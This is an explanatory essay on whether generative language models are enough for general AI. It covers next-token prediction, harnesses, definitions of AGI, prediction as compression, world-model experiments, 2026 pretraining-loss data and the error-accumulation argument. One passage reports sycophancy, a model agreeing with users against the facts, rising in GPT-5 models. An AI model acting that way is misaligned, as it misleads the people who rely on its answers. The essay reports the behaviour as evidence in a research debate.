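# Are generative models enough for general AI? What they supply and what else may be needed

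## Generative models, general AI and what the claim says

A generative model is a machine-learning model that can produce new data of the same kind it was trained on, such as text or images. The large language models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are generative models of text, and in 2026 they form the core of the most capable AI systems. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, including learning new ones.

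Researchers disagree about whether generative models are enough for general AI. Many think a generative model is a necessary part, but that developers must add planning, memory, contact with the physical world or learning from experience. Others think generative models are already close to enough, and some think general AI should be built around something else. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "generative model" and "general AI" cover, since a modern AI product includes much more than a network that predicts text.

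### Next-token prediction

In *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, Tewari (2025) compared definitions of generative AI from an encyclopedia, a news article and two textbooks. The definitions largely agree that the model needs training data, that its outputs resemble those data without copying them, and that a user can often steer the output with a prompt. Mathematically, the model is usually a probability distribution $p(x)$ over all possible pieces of data, and generating means drawing a sample from it.

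A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole sequence into a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This identity is exact and assumes nothing about language. The approximation comes from the network that estimates each factor and from the context window, which limits how much earlier text the network can use. According to Tewari, context windows had reached hundreds of thousands of tokens by 2025, and millions in some experimental systems.

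Developers train the network by next-token prediction. The network receives real text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that did come gets a higher probability. The procedure drives down the average log-loss, here in bits per token:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

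Suppose a toy model reads the three-word text "the dog barks" and gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Text so far | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (nothing) | 0.5 | 1 |
| dog | the | 0.25 | 2 |
| barks | the dog | 0.5 | 1 |

The whole text gets a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and the average loss is 4/3, or about 1.33 bits. Papers often report the perplexity, $2^L$, which is about 2.5 here. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among two and a half equally likely words. If training raises the probability of "dog" after "the" to 0.5, the probability of the text doubles to 0.125, the loss falls to 1 bit, and the perplexity falls to 2.

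The extra 0.25 has to come from other words that could follow "the", because the probabilities sum to one. If the training data also contain "the cat" and "the house", training on those examples shifts probability back to "cat" and "house". The loss over the whole collection is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so even a perfect model has some loss left. For a statistically stable source, this minimum loss is the entropy rate, the unpredictability that remains in each token given everything before it.

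Software generates text by picking a first token from the model's distribution, appending it, running the model again to get the next distribution, and repeating. It can pick the most probable token every time or draw at random, perhaps from only the top few. During training, the earlier tokens come from real text, but during generation they come from the model's own output. Some critics base their arguments on this mismatch.

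Many image and video generators use diffusion models. In training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to the data, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until a clean sample remains.

### Base models, reasoning models and harnesses

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer, because many documents contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions and good responses. A reasoning model gets another round of training, mostly reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they lead to a reward, such as one for a correct answer. The model learns to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer trained to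 match any body of text, so in the strict sense it is no longer a model of its original data.

That extra round makes a large difference on some tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's first puzzle set tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems, using coloured grids that take people about 30 seconds each. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the newest base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. The foundation dates the first real progress by language models to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

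A model on its own also cannot open a file or remember yesterday's work. The software around it, called a harness, handles that, and a model in a harness is an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the external system that controls what information the model receives, which tools it may call, where it stores its working state and when it stops. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change its surroundings; active management of the context window; and at least one control, such as a test or a limit, that works even if the model does not follow its instructions.

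The same model can do very different things with and without one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups. GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a harness that alternates between writing a proof and checking it, gave a correct one in 44 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, with an expert guiding it, failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry. Inside a harness called Pharos it found one in 20 hours without help. Liu helped build these systems and picked the cases, so they show that a harness can matter and leave open how often it does. (Liu also uses "base model" for any finished model without a harness, which is a different thing from a network with no training but prediction.)

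Some of the gain can come from the people who wrote the harness. In one of the ARC Prize Foundation's game environments, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% inside a harness that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. In another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation now excludes harnesses from its official scores because it holds that a general AI should not need outside preparation for each new task.

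### What counts as general AI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialised know-how of economic value. The ARC Prize Foundation defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that already has a very large number of skills could come close to meeting the first definition and still fail the second.

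OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to users to decide whether Astra fits the definition.

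Whether current generative systems count as AGI depends heavily on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, a human-style profile of abilities or efficiency of learning. The economic definition could not be applied without data on how much labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the individual results are dated because the systems have improved a lot since. But the definitions measure different things, so better models won't by themselves make them agree.

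The definition of general AI affects the case against generative models. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) doubts that scaling language models will produce AGI because they need vast amounts of data where people need a few examples, and because they are very expensive to train and run. Both reasons matter a lot if general AI means learning as efficiently as people do. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, the size of the training set hardly matters as long as the finished system can do the required tasks, which include continuing to learn.

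### "Necessary but not sufficient"

A part is necessary if nothing can be a general AI without it, and sufficient if anything that has it is a general AI. De Macedo's four conditions for a harness illustrate the same distinction. Each condition is necessary. For example, a system without the loop answers once and stops, and a system without tools cannot affect anything outside its own context. No condition is sufficient alone, but the four together are sufficient for a harness.

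One general AI with no generative model inside it would refute the claim that generative models are necessary. The strict version of that claim is already hard to defend, because people are generally intelligent and did not get there by reading the Internet. It can be true only if the brain also counts as a generative model. The practical version, that nobody knows another way to build general AI, is easier to support. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) observes that the later training of language models works only on top of a sufficiently large base model that has learned by predicting text. This is good evidence about the current method, but little evidence about methods nobody has tried at the same scale.

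The other half of the claim, "not sufficient", is trivially true if taken too literally, because a file of network parameters does nothing until software runs it. Three other readings are more interesting, and they differ in how much they accept the model can do.

| Reading | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The base model alone is not enough | A base model that does the full range of human cognitive work from a suitable prompt, with no further training |
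| Middle | The model after reward training is not enough without outside parts | A reasoning model that does the same with only the token-sampling loop around it |
| Wide | No system with such a model at its core will be enough | A general AI in which a language model makes the main decisions, whatever memory, tools and checkers surround it |

The wide reading implies the middle one, and the middle implies the narrow one. An argument for the narrow reading therefore does not establish the other two, although people often move from "predicting text is not enough" to "language models are a dead end" as if it did. The wide reading also fits badly with the part of the claim that holds generative models to be necessary. If the core of a general AI has to be something else, a generative model can be necessary only as a supporting part.

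In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2025) takes the middle reading, calling the language model "necessary but insufficient". Chang borrows psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2). On this view, a language model is a store of patterns that works like System 1, and reward training changes the patterns without adding System 2. The missing coordination layer would have to bring up the patterns that fit the task, check whether the written reasoning supports the answer, keep a record of earlier commitments, and decide when to assert, revise or refuse.

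Chang cites sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the facts, as evidence. It rose as OpenAI strengthened reasoning training across its GPT-5 models, reaching 11.4% in GPT-5.1. This shows that training had not removed the fault from a model that is now a year old, but it doesn't show that training cannot remove it, as Chang's argument requires.

It is also hard to say where "outside" the model begins. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write its steps before the answer, began as a technique that researchers outside OpenAI applied to the company's GPT-3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, OpenAI turned the idea into an internal harness and then into the model o1. The foundation expects other general ideas to be built into models in the same way. If they are, the middle reading could be right about every model of its day, even as later models gain the parts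 it lists as missing.

On the other side, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, comes close to saying that next-word prediction is sufficient. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) reports his argument that language is an "AGI-complete" task. He argues that a model needs grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well, and that a system that masters this task can take on an open-ended range of others. An obvious objection is that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, so in humans these abilities are separable from language. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation. But his argument also relies on the models' ability to call other software where they are weak, which concedes part of the middle reading. He also treats generality as separate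 from level of skill, so he counts even early language models as general, however poor they were. His argument therefore leaves open what else models may need to reach human-level performance.

### The early history of the claim

The first hopes for generative models were that they would help computers understand the world, and claims beyond that were modest. OpenAI's 2016 post *Generative models* called them "one of the most promising approaches" to this goal. A network of the time had perhaps 100 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes, and had to learn from some 200 gigabytes of images. It could not store them all, so it had to compress them by finding regularities, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to share a colour, that the world contains edges, and that certain objects appear against certain backgrounds. The post's main example was a network that turned 100 random numbers into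 an image of 64 by 64 pixels.

*Recent Progress in Generative Modeling*, an early set of slides by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is stronger in tone. It lists agents that achieve goals, a holistic understanding of the world and creative problem solving as next steps, and calls generative models "critical for many of the upcoming problems". That is close to calling them necessary for those problems, but nothing in the slides suggests they are sufficient. The slides list "understanding the world" and dialogue "that actually works" as speculative applications. In one project, which the 2016 post also describes, the generative model is clearly a component of a larger system. A reinforcement learner uses it to predict its environment and earns extra reward for actions that give the model new information.

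The best-known early statement of the component view came in 2019 from Ian Goodfellow, who invented generative adversarial networks, a kind of image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ian Goodfellow*, he said that deep learning "is like a component of a bigger system" and that so far nobody was really proposing it as the entire ingredient of intelligence. His example was the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which the deep network that estimates how good a position is forms only one part of the system. He was describing what people were building at the time, and he was talking about deep learning as a whole, which is a wider class than generative models. He was also optimistic that algorithms not so different from those of 2019 could learn a great deal from more computation and more varied data. Six years later the component view was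 in dispute, and Chang listed the opposing view, that current architectures may suffice with more computing power, data and training, as one of the main positions in the field.

In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, argued that incrementally improving mid-2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama was not a viable route to human-level AGI "in practical terms given realizable amounts of compute resources". He thought such models could still be a significant part of a viable route. His argument also covered chatbots and systems that call outside tools, as long as the language model performed most of the task and coordinated the other components. The paper is therefore an early statement of the wide reading, and it explicitly gives language models a supporting role. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks whom Goertzel quotes, was blunter and called them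 an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. He proposes a different kind of predictive model instead.

Goertzel's reason was that language models are "closed-scope". In his view, they look general because the Internet contains examples of so many tasks, but they cannot go far beyond those tasks, whereas people keep inventing new ones. In Musser's article Goertzel, by then a user of GPT-6 Astra, says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it still lacks a creative spark. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple version of that view. Liu's list of results includes an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, by a method that many mathematicians found new, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found working with Claude. Those answers were not on the Internet, but a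 great many other proofs were, so a defender of Goertzel can still argue that the models may go beyond everything people have proved and yet not start a kind of task that people have never written about.

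## What a network learns by predicting data

If a network can predict data well only by representing the process that produced it, then training on prediction could lead to very general abilities. Part of this argument is mathematical, because predicting well and compressing well are the same task. The rest is a claim about what networks learn, which researchers have tested by training small networks on data whose source they knew completely.

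### Prediction as compression

Compressing a file means storing it in fewer bits so that software can recover it exactly. A good code uses few bits for likely symbols and many for unlikely ones, and the best possible code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a symbol of probability $p$. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a base model's average log-loss is therefore also the average number of bits it needs to encode each token. Next-token training directly reduces that number.

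On long sequences, arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of the best possible total. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual first token's piece, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the last piece is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities. For "the dog barks", the three-word text from the previous section, the width is 0.0625, or 1/16, and picking out a piece that small takes about 4 bits. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the text.

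Now suppose that a sequence consists of groups of three symbols. The first two in each group are coin flips, 0 or 1. The third is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The only possible groups are 000, 011, 101 and 110, but a predictor doesn't know this at the start. This is what 1,000 groups cost:

| Predictor | Each coin flip | Each third symbol | All 3,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has found no rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3,000 bits |
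| Gives the correct third symbol a probability of 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.15 bits | about 2,152 bits |
| Has learned the rule fully | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2,000 bits |

Counting how often each symbol occurs saves nothing, because 0 and 1 are equally common. Looking only at the previous symbol doesn't help either, because the third symbol matches the second only half the time. To save the thousand bits, a predictor has to track where each group starts and combine its two flips. The remaining 2,000 bits are random, so no predictor can save them.

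A network could achieve this saving by comparing the two flips or by storing a table of the four possible groups, so the saving doesn't show which form the rule takes inside the network. If each check symbol depended on 20 flips, a table would need 1,048,576 entries, and a small network would need a more compact method. Compression therefore favours general rules most strongly when there are too many cases to store, though training may still fail to find the rule.

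Language models can find regularities that carry over to data very different from their training text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It shrank image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That size makes it impractical for compressing small files, but the result is fairly strong evidence that the model picks up patterns beyond grammar.

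### Predicting the end of a detective story

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, in a public conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He imagined a model reading a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. To do so reliably, it would have to follow the plot and work out who did it.

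The same month, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutskever used this idea to argue that prediction could go beyond human ability. He said that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings. A good enough model could therefore work out what a person with far more insight than anyone alive would do, even though no such person wrote any of its training data. If this is right, even the narrow reading of "not enough" is false, because a base model with a suitable prompt could do the full range of human work.

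Predicting text can demand more than writing it. In *GPTs Are Predictors, Not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the example of text that lists a hash followed by the data that produced it. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The person who made the list only had to compute the hash from the data, while a perfect predictor would have to work out the data from the hash. Next-token prediction can therefore reward abilities beyond those of humans. The same example shows that no realistic network will reach the lowest possible loss, and the detective argument is about a predictor close to that limit.

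During training, a network improves most where its loss is easiest to reduce. Suppose a detective novel has eight suspects and 100,000 tokens. Solving the case raises the probability of the right name from 1/8 to nearly 1, which reduces the total loss by about 3 bits, or 0.00003 bits per token. Better predictions of punctuation could easily reduce it more. A model can also get part of the 3-bit reduction from genre conventions, such as the tendency for the culprit to be someone the reader has been led to trust. Reasoning about clues still lowers the loss, and the reductions add up over millions of texts in which people hide, infer or explain things. But the average loss could fall a long way before the model becomes good at solving such cases.

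According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the OpenAI team behind that model built on this general idea by treating pretraining (the prediction stage of training) as compression. The team held that a model that predicts unseen data well must have discovered structure in the data. The test requires unseen data because a network that has only memorised its training text gains nothing on new text. Good predictions still don't show which structure the network has found.

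### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) looked for that structure in a network small enough to examine. They trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on the moves of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. The network received only sequences of square names such as "E3", with no rules and no picture of a board. After it had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The team then trained another network without the games that start with one particular opening move, almost a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorising games is a poor explanation for the accuracy.

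To test whether the network kept track of the board, the team used probes. A probe is a small separate network that predicts a piece of information from the main network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the team applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network.

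A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the team also altered the network's activations until the probe read a board with one disc changed, then let the network continue. If the network relied on this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered position. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors relative to the new board without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game can produce, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the best kind of evidence in the debate because it shows that changing the representation changes the network's predictions.

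The first probes had to be fairly complex, which left some doubt about how much they were computing the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network labels each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour. With those labels, a simple weighted sum of the activations recovers the board with about 99% accuracy. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) traced much of the network's computation of the board to many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. Learning to predict moves had given the network a usable representation of the board, though apparently without a single compact version of the rules.

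### Taxi routes and orbits

Othello-GPT's success depended on its training data. When Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied stricter tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the network trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did badly, although both almost always predicted legal moves. Skilled players avoid most of the moves the rules allow, so their games contain less information about the rules.

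In that study's main experiment, the researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between pairs of intersections in New York City. A network trained on shortest routes proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations in about 91% of cases. By the standards of the first Othello experiments, the network seemed to have learned the map.

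The stricter tests came from the theory of finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs consistently only about 10% of the time. It also did poorly on the reverse test, which checks whether a network can tell different intersections apart by the routes possible from them. When the researchers drew the map implied by the network's directions, it included streets that do not exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles.

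These faults mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with another legal one, as might happen if a road were closed, the share of trips the network completed fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on far more data, from random walks through the city, handled detours much better and passed the reverse test almost perfectly. But it treated matching routes consistently only about half the time, so its map of the city was still not coherent.

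Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about a law of nature in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's law of gravity. The forces it produced were wrong, and the formulas fitted to them were nonsensical and differed for each sample of solar systems. The researchers also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) orbits with some of the forces filled in and asked for the rest. These models, all now more than a year old, did not apply Newton's law either, although it appears many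 times in their training data.

The network did not need Newton's law to predict the next position of a planet on a stable orbit, because an ellipse is enough. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues replied to the orbit study in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They had the network predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to its inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a curve to a long history, and it developed internal representations of the force.

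The reply shows that the failure arises in a particular training set-up, not in every network that learns by prediction. But the researchers who fixed it knew they were looking for Newton's law, and they chose restrictions that favored it. Together, the two studies weaken the compression argument's claim that a network must represent the true source of its data to predict well. Any representation that works on the data at hand is enough. A network is more likely to represent the true source when the data are varied and shortcuts are hard to learn.

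### The generative AI paradox

These experiments used small networks and artificial data. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar gap in large commercial models of text and images. It proposed that training on expert output teaches a model to produce such output without a matching ability to understand it. In people, basic understanding almost always comes first, so someone who can write a good legal argument can usually answer simple questions about it.

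The study tested understanding through selection, in which a model had to pick the right answer for a task from several options, and questioning, in which it had to answer questions about a text or picture that a model had produced. The models could outperform people at generation, but they consistently did worse than people on both tests of understanding, and misleading options threw them off more easily. Their generation and understanding scores were also less closely correlated than people's.

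Part of this gap may come from the tests. A model that writes its own answer can give any good one, while a multiple-choice question can include wrong options designed to be tempting. The language models tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The more lasting point is that when a person writes an expert answer, it is reasonable to assume they have a whole set of related abilities, but in a generative model each of those abilities needs its own test.

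A later study found a similar gap without relying on the difference between writing and choosing. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they often failed to recognise, produce or edit examples of it. On a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means guessing, the failure rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. For example, a model could explain a rhyme scheme correctly and then supply a word that doesn't rhyme. These results fit the taxi study well, since the systems in both handle common requests well but lack the consistency that a single underlying understanding would give. Both studies date from mid-2025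 at the latest, and neither shows that the gap persists in stronger models.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

Outsiders could not see how well the leading companies' base models predict until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. This is close to the component view of generative models, with most of the intelligence in one component. Pachocki also proposes that AI developers track perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

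OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The chart shows log-perplexity, which is the same average loss calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2 (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to a drop from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token. The typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 47%.

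Most of the improvement since GPT-4 is very recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate. The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend, and the data are compatible with a factor of about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

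The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the break occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as that year.

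The measurements have weaknesses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose one model encodes a passage as 25 tokens at 1 bit each, and another as 20 longer tokens at 1.25 bits each. Both compress the passage to 25 bits, but the second has a 25% higher loss per token. OpenAI also admits that it used little test data. Another worry is that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress.

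### What a lower loss says about ability

Loss is a good guide to the quality of a base model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan also points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not measure whatever that later stage adds.

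By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved enormously. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

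The best estimate of the split comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for tokenizers. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result changed little when he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which weakens the objection about OpenAI's test on code. It is unknown whether the figure holds for the leading closed models.

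The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example in long written reasoning, and that the relative contributions of this factor and lower loss have varied over time in OpenAI's models. If so, benchmark scores could rise while loss stays flat, as they did up to 2025, and need not jump when loss drops. METR presents this as a hypothesis, which would be easier to test if companies also published how their models perform without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that performance without written reasoning does improve as base-model loss falls.

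Even if loss reliably tracked overall ability, it would not be enough to predict which abilities come next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on the scale. A model can also be capable without a low loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss becomes infinite at the first Z in a test text, but the model could still be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

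## Arguments that predicting one token at a time cannot be enough

Some critics think the limits of next-token prediction follow from how it works, regardless of how a particular model scores on tests. Yann LeCun has argued that small errors accumulate over a long text and that a network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Learning theorists have added that a model that matches its training data well must sometimes generate falsehoods.

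### Error accumulation

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token from the ones before it. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called such models "doomed". Suppose each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

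$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. In his slides, LeCun calls this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025.

The algebra is right, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. The last one matters a great deal. If a model catches and repairs 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.05%:

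| Length in tokens | No repair | 55% repaired | 95% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 64% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.1% | 61% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.7% |

The 95% is only an illustration, but the 55% is close to a measured figure. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by AI agents that were operating computers. Without help, the agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 32.8% in web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. These are errors in actions, such as clicking the wrong field, so the rates don't carry over directly to tokens, but they do suggest that 95% is optimistic for agents of that generation, which is about a year old. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they had repaired every error, but only 18.0% when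 they had repaired some and left others.

Repairing a fixed share of errors only slows the fall in LeCun's curve. If a model repairs 95% of its errors, a text can be 20 times as long for the same chance of success, but that chance still falls towards zero as the text grows. If the model can recover at any later point, its chance of being on track levels off above zero. Miranda describes this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. Suppose a model on track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and a model off track recovers with probability 0.2. In the long run it is on track 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%, of the time, however long the text gets. This description fits written reasoning, where only the final answer has to be right, but not a task in which every step counts or a mistake is irreversible, such as sending a payment.

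An early online discussion, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, likewise argued that a model reasoning in writing can write down a wrong estimate and then correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested whether failed reasoning could be rescued by having the model continue several times from the last valid step before the error. Some of the failed attempts then led to correct answers, while others still failed in every continuation.

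Errors also differ in how much they matter. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a text depends on a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and that most of the rest are easy to predict from their surroundings. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only those tokens can ruin a text, and each has a 1% chance of doing so, a text of 1,000 tokens has a $0.99^{90}$, or about 40%, chance of being correct. But if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, that chance still falls exponentially as the text gets longer. The argument therefore depends on the number growing more slowly than length. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, but they have not measured this growth and the error rates together on any one benchmark.

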